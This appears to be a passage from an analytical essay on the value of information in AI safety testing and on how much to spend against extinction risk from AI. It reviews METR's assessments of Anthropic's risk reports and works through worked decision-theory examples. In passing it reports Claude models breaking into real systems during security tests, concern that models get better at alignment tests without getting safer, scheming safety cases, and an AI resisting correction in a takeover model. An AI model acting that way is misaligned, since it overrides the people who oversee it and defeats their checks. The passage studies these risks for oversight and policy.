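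By September there was a new version, Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) could access for ten business days, half the minimum that the European Commission's chapter suggests for most evaluations of large-scale risks. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It did the work under an unpaid agreement, so the price to Anthropic is a poor guide to what such an evaluation costs. By November, another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), had reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

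Checking what models have already done can also be a huge job. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. The search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A simple scan checked 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

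If each review by Claude cost ten cents, reviewing every record would cost $48 million, while reviewing only the flagged ones would cost $920,000. The cheap first scan makes such a search affordable, but Claude doesn't review any records the scan fails to flag.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Nobody can run 300,000 trials to see how often an AI system causes a catastrophe. Anthropic instead supports its conclusions about misalignment with an argument that has eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere without the company noticing is very unlikely. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog.

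In October 2026, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

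The two judgements are compatible. A doctor can think a patient is probably healthy and still say that the tests were too poor to rule out cancer. However, METR's reason for agreeing may not last, because limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. METR had difficulty finding an upper limit for Mythos 5, which suggests that outsiders could struggle to tell when that protection has gone.

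The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which was about the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then appeared without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had removed it, saying that it could help other developers advance faster.

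That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors cannot check companies' safety claims the way they check accounts, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies do publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at those tests.

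## The value of information

The 300,000-case test of the triage system costs $6 million. Whether it is worth that much depends on what the developer would do with the result. Decision theorists measure a test's worth by its value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding with the result rather than without it.

*Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a paper about the Great Barrier Reef, traces the idea of the value of information to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work on statistical decisions at Harvard in 1961. Ronald Howard developed it further in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Health economists now use it to choose which uncertainties to study, and ecologists use it to decide when to stop monitoring a species and start protecting it.

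### Perfect information

With perfect information, the developer would know for certain whether the triage system has the hidden defect. Releasing a sound system gains $300 million. Releasing a defective one brings the same gain but causes $1 billion of harm, for a net loss of $700 million. Withholding the system has a value of zero in both cases.

| Policy | If defective (10%) | If sound (90%) | Average |
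|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | −$700 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | 0 | $300 million | $270 million |

Without knowing whether the system is safe, the developer should release it, for an average gain of $200 million. Knowing would raise the average to $270 million, so perfect information is worth $70 million. That $70 million comes entirely from the 10% chance of avoiding a $700 million loss.

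*Using social values in the prioritization of research*, a paper on ecology, gives the general formula. If *a* is an action, *θ* is the unknown fact and *u*(*a*, *θ*) is the result of taking that action when that fact is true:

value of perfect information = E[max *u*(*a*, *θ*)] − max E[*u*(*a*, *θ*)]

E stands for the expected value, and max for the result of the best action. In the first term, the developer learns the fact before choosing an action. In the second, it chooses the action with the highest expected value without learning the fact.

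Perfect information is worth $70 million here, and no real test can be worth more. A developer can therefore turn down an $80 million test without asking how accurate it is.

### Tests that make mistakes

For an imperfect test, the developer picks the best action after each possible result *x*, using whatever probabilities that result leaves it with:

value of a test = E[max E(*u*(*a*, *θ*) given *x*)] − max E[*u*(*a*, *θ*)]

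Suppose a test catches 80% of defects and wrongly fails 5% of sound systems. There is an 8% chance that the system is defective and the test catches it, which saves $700 million, for an average gain of $56 million. There is also a 4.5% chance that the system is sound and the test fails it, which loses $300 million, for an average loss of $13.5 million. The test is therefore worth $42.5 million, before subtracting its price.

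This assumes the developer withholds any system that fails, which is the right choice here. A failure raises the chance of a defect from 10% to 64%, and releasing the system then would lose $340 million on average.

Now suppose the developer had good reason to put the chance of a defect at 2% before the test. A failure would raise it only to about 25%, because most of the systems that failed would be sound. Releasing would still gain about $54 million on average, so the developer should release whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing even though it is as accurate as before.

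The central result of the theory is that a test has no decision value if it could not change the decision. Allenbrand (2026) proves this for medical tests in *DECIDE-Lab*. If one action is best after every possible result, testing first gives the same average outcome as taking that action without the test. The test has positive value if one action is clearly best after one result and a different action is clearly best after another. Allenbrand works for Quest Diagnostics, which sells laboratory tests, so the warning that an accurate test can be worthless goes somewhat against the employer's interest.

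A free test can never make an ideal decision-maker worse off, because they can always ignore the result. But *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that information can harm people who count the same evidence twice, such as a doctor who forgets that an AI's advice already takes account of a blood test.

A company board could make the same mistake with audits. Suppose it thinks a system has a 75% chance of a defect, and the system passes the 80% test. The chance falls to about 39%, which is still too high for release. If an auditor then writes a favourable report based on the same test, and the board treats it as new evidence, the board will put the chance at about 12% and release the system, at an average loss of $87 million.

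### Where testing is worth most

If the chance of a defect is *q*, releasing the triage system is worth 300 − 1,000*q* million dollars on average, so releasing and withholding are equally good at *q* = 30%. Perfect information is worth 700*q* million dollars below that point, because the developer avoids releasing a bad system, and 300(1 − *q*) million dollars above it, because the developer avoids shelving a good one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a similar two-part formula for imperfect medical tests.

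| Chance of a defect | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | $0.7 million | 0 |
| 2% | Release | $14 million | 0 |
| 10% | Release | $70 million | $42.5 million |
| 30% | Either | $210 million | $157.5 million |
| 50% | Withhold | $150 million | $72.5 million |
| 90% | Withhold | $30 million | 0 |

The value of testing peaks at $210 million, when the developer is least sure whether to release the system. A system that is 90% likely to be defective is far more dangerous than one that is 10% likely to be, but testing it is worth less because the developer should already be planning to withhold it.

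### The best size of test

The developer can also choose how many recorded cases to buy. If the defect exists, it causes a death in a fraction *p* of cases, or 1 in 100,000, and *n* cases have a chance of about 1 − e^(−*np*) of including at least one. Suppose that only the defect causes such deaths, so that the test never fails a sound system. Its value in millions of dollars is then:

value of *n* cases = 70(1 − e^(−*np*))

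One more case adds $700 × e^(−*np*) to this value, so the first is worth $700. Each case costs $20, and the developer should keep buying until the next one is worth only that much. This happens when e^(−*np*) = 1/35, which gives *np* = 3.56, or about 355,000 cases.

| Cases | Cost | Value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.2 million | $6.7 million | $6.5 million |
| 100,000 | $2 million | $44.2 million | $42.2 million |
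| 300,000 | $6 million | $66.5 million | $60.5 million |
| 355,000 | $7.1 million | $68.0 million | $60.9 million |
| 1 million | $20 million | $70.0 million | $50.0 million |
| 3 million | $60 million | $70.0 million | $10.0 million |

The best test costs $7.1 million and is worth about $68 million, though it would still miss an existing defect about 3% of the time. Running the 300,000 cases that the rule of three requires for the conventional 95% confidence would be nearly as good, but only by coincidence. If each case cost $200, the best number would be about 125,000, which would catch the defect only 71% of the time. The right level of confidence depends on how much evidence costs and how much a mistake costs.

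This flattening is typical. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) explains that the value of a sample never falls as the sample grows, and that it approaches the value of perfect information. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) shows how quickly this can happen with real patients. With data on all 23,034 people in one validation sample, further evidence about a clinical risk model was worth nothing at most of the thresholds a doctor might use for treatment and almost nothing at the remaining one.

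The value of testing also depends on the starting probability of a defect. If it is 0.1%, the first case is worth only $7, so the developer should not buy any. If it is 50%, the developer would initially plan to withhold the system, and release would become the better choice only after about 85,000 clean cases, costing $1.7 million. A smaller test would be a waste because it could not change the decision, while the best test, at about 517,000 cases, would be worth $148 million.

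A developer can also stop as soon as one death turns up in the records, because that is enough to decide the question. Stopping then would save about $500,000 on average in the original example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released a tool that similarly ends a test once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

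How much an estimate helps with a decision depends on its distance from the decision threshold as well as its precision. Suppose a company would withhold any model that helps with an attack more than 1% of the time. If a model has helped in 12 of its first 40 attempts, the company should clearly withhold it under that rule, although the estimate is still rough. If a model's true rate is close to 1%, even a fairly precise estimate may leave the decision open.

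### Research on global catastrophes

The hospital calculation puts a price of $10 million on each death. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids such prices for global catastrophic risks, partly because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett instead compares protective measures by how much they cut the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar. Research is worth buying as long as the best measure after the research, with the research bill added to its cost, cuts more risk per dollar than the best measure before it. That leads to this formula:

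value of research = E[cost of old choice × (risk cut by new choice ÷ risk cut by old choice) − cost of new choice]

Suppose a government plans to spend $10 billion on a measure that cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 a year. Researchers then find another measure at the same price that cuts it by 1.2 in 10,000. By the formula, the research was worth $10 billion × 1.2 − $10 billion, or $2 billion.

Barrett's illustration compares two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from asteroids that are easy to see. Storing a year's food for everyone on Earth costs $1,800 billion and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. A simulation draws these percentages and the size of each risk at random 10,000 times.

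| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Better measure on average | Food stockpile | Asteroid tracking |
| Chance that it really is the better one | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

The value is higher when nuclear war is included and the choice is less certain. The $400 million is harder to interpret. If perfect information changes the choice in only 0.1% of the 10,000 simulated cases, that is about ten cases. If those ten account for the whole $400 million average, the information must be worth an average of $400 billion in each, and a slightly different set of random draws could give a very different answer.

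Barrett's formula can also give research a positive value when the best measure stays the same, which departs from the central result above. It is hard to see how the research would help in that case, unless it changed how much of the measure people bought.

Barrett calls the example highly idealised and acknowledges that no single well-funded body exists to make the choice. The model also leaves out budget limits and the timing of decisions. It usefully shows that billions of dollars of research could be justified without putting a price on civilisation, but its numbers should carry little weight.

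### When an evaluation is worth its burden

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) draw on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office to work out what proportionality means in practice.

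An evaluation has to pass three tests. It must be suitable, meaning it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome evaluation is as informative. And its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes money, staff time, compute and intrusion into the company's business, and it counts for more when the company is small.

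Mougan and colleagues compare three benchmarks for whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model towards code with planted flaws, so a model that fails even this is unlikely to manage a real attack. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to cost the most. All three pass the test of necessity, because each can provide a level of information that the others can't provide more cheaply.

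In this example, the test of necessity eliminates none of the three, so the regulator still has to decide how much information is worth paying for. Mougan and colleagues call this an open challenge. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear.

In the hospital example, suppose a $200,000 screening test flags every defective system but also half of the sound ones. The developer releases any system the screen clears and runs the $7.1 million test only on the 55% it flags. The average cost of testing a system falls from $7.1 million to about $4.1 million, and the developer catches just as many defects.

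Value of information could also help weigh a test's benefit against its cost, because it expresses both in the same unit. It would correct a weakness in the proportionality approach too. Mougan and colleagues judge a test by how much it reveals about the risk, but even a very revealing test is not worth paying for if the company and the regulator would do the same thing whatever it found. This matters more as evidence gets more expensive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that testing models responsibly on serious, unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

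### Uses on real AI systems

Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model. But no developer appears to have published a value-of-information calculation for such a decision, and the closest examples come from medicine.

*Artificial Intelligence for Caries Detection* (Schwendicke, Cejudo Grano de Oro et al., 2022) evaluated software that finds tooth decay on X-rays. In its simulation of German dental care, a tooth lasted 62.8 years on average with the software and cost €378 to look after, compared with 60.4 years and €419 without it. The software was therefore probably the better choice.

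Removing all of that doubt was worth €12.40 per tooth. Knowing whether the patients had a high or low risk of decay was worth €6.61, and training the software on more data was worth €0.87. Knowing the software's exact price, which could be anywhere from €4 to €12 per use, was worth nothing because no price in that range would have changed the choice. These figures assume that the payer would pay nothing extra to keep a tooth longer. Perfect information for a million teeth would be worth €12.4 million. The study is about whether dentists should adopt the software, not whether its developer should release it.

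Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, came closer to a decision about deployment but declined to calculate the value of perfect information. The study concerns a cheap correction to software that searches medical records. It improved the search in 6 of 13 set-ups and made it worse in 7, by similar amounts. Installing it everywhere therefore makes sense only if more than half of all systems would benefit. Mikkelsen looked at 55 published systems and found that nobody had tried the correction on any of them, so there was no defensible way to estimate that proportion.

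Mikkelsen asked how likely a benefit must be before a hospital should test the correction on its own records. The threshold was 21% for a test under one set of conditions and 7% for a test under six, because the larger test makes fewer mistakes. Very small tests were worse than no test. With only ten documents, about two thirds of the harmful cases looked beneficial.

A developer can decide whether to buy a test without settling on the chance of a defect in the triage system. If the 80% test costs $5 million, it is worth buying whenever that chance is between about 3.5% and 66%, so someone who believes 5% and someone who believes 50% can both support buying it. This seems the most practical use of the method for AI, because people's estimates of the danger differ enormously but many may fall within such a range.

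### The choices available

The $70 million figure assumes that the developer can only release the system or withhold it. If the developer could also repair the defect for $40 million, but only after finding it, perfect information would be worth $96 million, because a defective system could still earn $260 million after the repair. If the same repair worked without finding the defect first, the developer could make it regardless and earn $260 million for certain. Perfect information would then be worth only $36 million, which is what the developer would save on average by not repairing a sound system.

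For advanced AI, the list of actions may need to include some taken well before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Axios that release to the public is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training. A dangerous result at that stage could lead a company to change the training, restrict its own staff's use of the model or improve its security, while a result just before release would come too late for some of these.

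Information also has no decision value unless somebody acts on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other priorities may override an accurate evaluation. If there is a 50% chance that the triage developer would release a system it knew to be defective, perfect information is worth $35 million instead of $70 million. The same information can be worth nothing to a developer that would bear only a small part of the harm.

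Outsiders often cannot tell whether a result affected a decision. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models could not scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers do not share. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not establish whether the company had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

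Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, evaluators would state which decisions a result informs and which outcomes would trigger which actions. A company that writes this down before the test has to work out whether any result would change its plans, and will find it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

### Information for other developers

A calculation for one company leaves out the test's value to everyone else who could use the result. Suppose five other developers sell similar triage systems with the same possible defect and the same stakes. Perfect information is worth $70 million to each of the six, or $420 million in all. The best test for the whole group has about 535,000 cases and costs $10.7 million, about 50% more than the best test for one company. A company that considers only its own decision will therefore test too little, although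 in this example the shortfall is modest. More would be wasted if all six companies paid for the same test and kept the results secret.

Companies and countries may have their own reasons to share information. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a developer that finds a new system could help criminals around the world and warns others so they can reduce the danger. But methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive, since they might help attackers as well as testers.

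### Waiting when harm is irreversible

Sometimes the cheapest way to test for a defect is to wait. Suppose a foreign hospital group already uses a nearly identical triage system, and in a year the developer can learn from its records whether the defect exists. If waiting costs the developer $30 million of the $300 million benefit, waiting and then deciding is worth 0.9 × $270 million, or $243 million, compared with $200 million for releasing now. Waiting is the better choice as long as it costs less than about $78 million.

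In simple decision theory, whether to adopt something and whether to study it further are separate questions. If adoption looks good on average, one should adopt now and keep studying. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) explains that this holds only if the decision-maker is risk-neutral and adoption has no irrecoverable costs. Otherwise, the uncertainty is itself a reason to wait. Waiting keeps the developer's choices open, and economists call this benefit option value.

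Information is worth less when the developer can undo a mistake quickly. Suppose it could release the triage system now and withdraw it after the first death. A defective system would then kill one patient instead of 100, after about 100,000 uses. Releasing the system immediately would be worth about $269 million on average, and perfect information beforehand would add less than $1 million. If nobody connected the deaths with the software until the 30th, perfect information would be worth $21 million, which is still less than a third of its value when the system can't be withdrawn.

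Good monitoring can therefore replace much of the testing before release, although a few patients would die if the defect exists. It cannot do so when anyone can download and keep the model's files, or when the harm is complete before anybody notices it.

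## Extinction risk in cost-benefit analysis

Extinction is the clearest case of a harm that is complete before anybody can recall the system or compensate the victims, so people have to pay for any protection in advance. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much a society should pay, using the value of a statistical life that American agencies apply to roads and pollution. Jones counts only people already alive and still arrives at several per cent of national output a year. Some of the figures seem to rest on mismatched units, but the method is useful and still supports very large sums at higher risks.

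### The price of a 1% risk

If avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. The United States produces about $85,000 per person per year. Americans should therefore be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

This can be reasonable because a person who survives may live another 40 years. Spread over 10 to 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or roughly 6% to 12% of output. That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less to remove only part of it.

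Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People cut back their economic activity enough to reduce the country's output by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. But the pandemic was fairly short, and Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with two colleagues, he found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of a year's output to avoid a death rate of 0.44%. Covid was also visibly killing people, which makes sacrifice easier to accept. The comparison shows that a country can give up a lot of output to avoid deaths, but it is a poor guide to how much it should give up.

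### Jones's model

The model has one dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the main case. At the end of it, humanity either dies out or is safe from AI for good. Until then, people divide their output between consumption and reducing the risk. They choose the amount of safety spending, *x*, that maximises:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *c* is consumption, u(*c*) is the satisfaction people get from it, and δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction after they spend *x*. *V* is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β reduces it slightly because it comes later.

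From the marginal rule, by which the last dollar does equal good in either use, Jones derives a formula for *s*, the share of output that goes to safety:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

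For a cautious estimate, Jones supposes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. With a risk of 1%, the formula gives:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The share *s* is then also about 1.8%. This is only a rough guide, because the effectiveness of spending and the remaining risk change as spending rises.

### What the model recommends

For a fuller answer, Jones needs a curve that relates spending to risk. In the main case the initial risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part, a second year's output would remove half of what was left, and so on:

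risk left = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of output spent)

Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of output every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of output and lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of output per year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
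| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
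| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the recommended budget. If spending a year's output would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the recommended share of output falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because people can stop spending sooner.

Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years. In two further sets of simulations, Jones gave some weight to future people or allowed initial risks of up to 10%.

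| | Original ranges | Weight on future people | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of output | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations where zero is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations where at least 1% is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The 8.1% is the average of the best budgets from 10 million simulations, each of which assumes that society knows how large the risk is and how effectively spending reduces it. A real government has to choose a single budget without knowing either, and the best choice under that uncertainty may differ from the average.

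### When to spend nothing

Zero was the best amount in a third of the original simulations, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Three quantities determine when this happens:

- ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's output would remove.
- *T* is the length of the period in years.
- *W* is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of output.

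Suppose people start by giving up a very small share *s* of output in each of the *T* years. They spend *sT* years of output in total, which removes roughly a fraction ξ*sT* of the removable risk. That is worth ξ*sTW*. The model sets the cost at *s*, so people should spend nothing if ξ*sTW* is less than *s*, or:

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

In the main case, a life is worth about 120 years of output once Jones allows for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger comes. The removable risk is 0.5%, so *W* is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6. The condition then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, well above 1. If the removable part of the risk were a fifth as large, the result would be 0.6, and if the initial risk were 0.1%, it would be 0.3. In either case, people should spend nothing.

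### Ten years of costs

There seems to be a mistake in this condition. People give up the share *s* in each of the ten years, so the cost should be *sT* years of output instead of *s*. The model counts all ten years of spending when it works out how far the risk falls, but it charges people for only one. With the full cost included, *T* cancels out and the condition for spending nothing becomes:

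ξ × *W* < 1

In the main case this gives 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A more exact calculation gives about 0.4, which is still below 1, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The conclusion is the same in dollars. In the model people consume everything they don't spend on safety, so a year's output is about $56,000 per person. Spending the recommended 1.58 years of output would cost each person about $88,000 and cut their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

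For a ten-year period, counting the full cost has the same effect on the model as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% share is then correct for an initial risk of 10%, and 8.3% is correct for a risk of 5%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The simulation averages must also be too high, but correcting them would require rerunning the simulations.

The rough estimate of 1.8% needs a similar correction because it is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person. Spread over ten years, that is $100 each per year, or about 0.18% of consumption. For 330 million Americans, it would still come to $33 billion a year.

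These corrections weaken the claim that a 1% risk justifies spending at least 1% of output a year. They matter much less if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In the corrected model, risks that high would still justify spending between 8% and 16% of output a year.

Jones has kept to the original figures. In a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones said the exact number is unknown but is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

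### The case without the far future

Some philosophers argue for spending heavily on extinction risk because extinction would prevent vast numbers of future people from living. This argument belongs to longtermism, the view that making the distant future go well matters a great deal. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on it, because many people reject its premise and because it could require today's citizens to make extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in the risk, a policy no democratic government could keep for long.

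"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending than governments do now. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and uses published estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

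The proposed programme includes better laboratory safety, vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value it as follows:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so the programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
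2. Among 330 million Americans, that avoids 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes ten years later and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

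This is a strong argument for the programme as a whole, but we can infer much less from it about AI. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their cautious method, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A reduction of that size may well be achievable, but the calculation for the whole programme does not show that it is.

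### How much safety a dollar buys

Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $2.2 million for each expected American death avoided. In Jones's main case, even the first dollars spent avoid deaths at a cost of about $16 million each. The value placed on a life is similar in both papers, so this difference in cost is why the programme passes an ordinary cost-benefit test and the corrected version of Jones's main case fails it.

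Both figures are judgements rather than measurements. Jones assumes that spending a year's output would remove half of the removable risk because this seems a reasonable middle value. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, which is plausible for such a broad programme.

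On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars removes risk at almost the same rate as the next hundred billion. But people usually start with the cheapest and most promising projects, so early spending may do far more good than the curve implies. A society might then be right to spend $10 billion on AI safety but not $1 trillion, even if the full trillion reduced risk by as much as Jones assumes. Early spending could also achieve nothing, if safety research needs a breakthrough that more money would not speed up.

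### The weight of future people

One version of Jones's model adds a single future generation, as large as today's population, and values each new life at twice the remaining life of an average American, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. This generation is far smaller than the trillions of future people that longtermists have in mind, but including it raises the recommended share from 15.8% to 29.5%. In the corrected model, a 1% risk justifies no spending for the sake of the living alone, but with the extra generation the best amount is about 5% of output a year.

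Shulman and Thornley would have a government give future people as much weight as its citizens do, funding projects for the distant future to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

Such refuges would save few of the people alive today, so they would fail a test that counted only present lives. For most other projects, Shulman and Thornley expect the two approaches to agree. They also expect the gains from further spending to shrink quickly, because each safeguard leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that an outbreak then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. If safer research halved the first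 probability, it would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. An early-warning system that halved the second would then remove only another 0.25 points.

A limit based on what living people will pay is democratic, but it leaves out future people, who have the most at stake and cannot vote or pay. People's views also depend on how the question is framed. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley describe, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

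### A tenth of consumption, for ever

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger numbers than Jones. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity, in a world where AI has taken over the important decisions and made the economy grow much faster. The AI might have the wrong goals from the start, in which case everyone dies immediately. Or it might start with good goals but resist correction when they turn out to be flawed, in which case everyone dies 50 years later. They calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove both dangers.

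If each danger has a probability of 1%, the planner would give up at least 10%. The lowest calculated figure is about 12%, with growth of 5% a year and a discount rate of 5%. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, it is about 25%. Under the same conditions, the planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

The sacrifice is less severe than it sounds because income is growing rapidly. After ten years of 30% growth, consumption in the model is about 20 times today's level. Losing a quarter of it would still leave people about 15 times as rich as today, although the first few years would be hard.

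Growiec and Prettner say the 10% holds even for computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate that the probability of extinction from AI is below 0.01%. This comparison is misleading because the planner's 10% applies when a takeover is certain and the two dangers together create a risk of about 2%. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of LeCun's view, AI has only a 0.5% chance of taking over. If the planner used that chance, the lowest sacrifice would fall from 12% of consumption to less than 0.1%.

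The results also depend on how good life is today. The calculations imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. If consumption were only 50 times that level, people would have less to lose, and the lowest figure would fall from 12% to about 5%.

These figures are the most the planner would pay for complete safety. Growiec and Prettner, unlike Jones, do not model how much safety the money would buy. Their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety may be true, but it doesn't follow from willingness to pay alone, because it also depends on how much risk the extra spending would remove.

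### Several catastrophes at once

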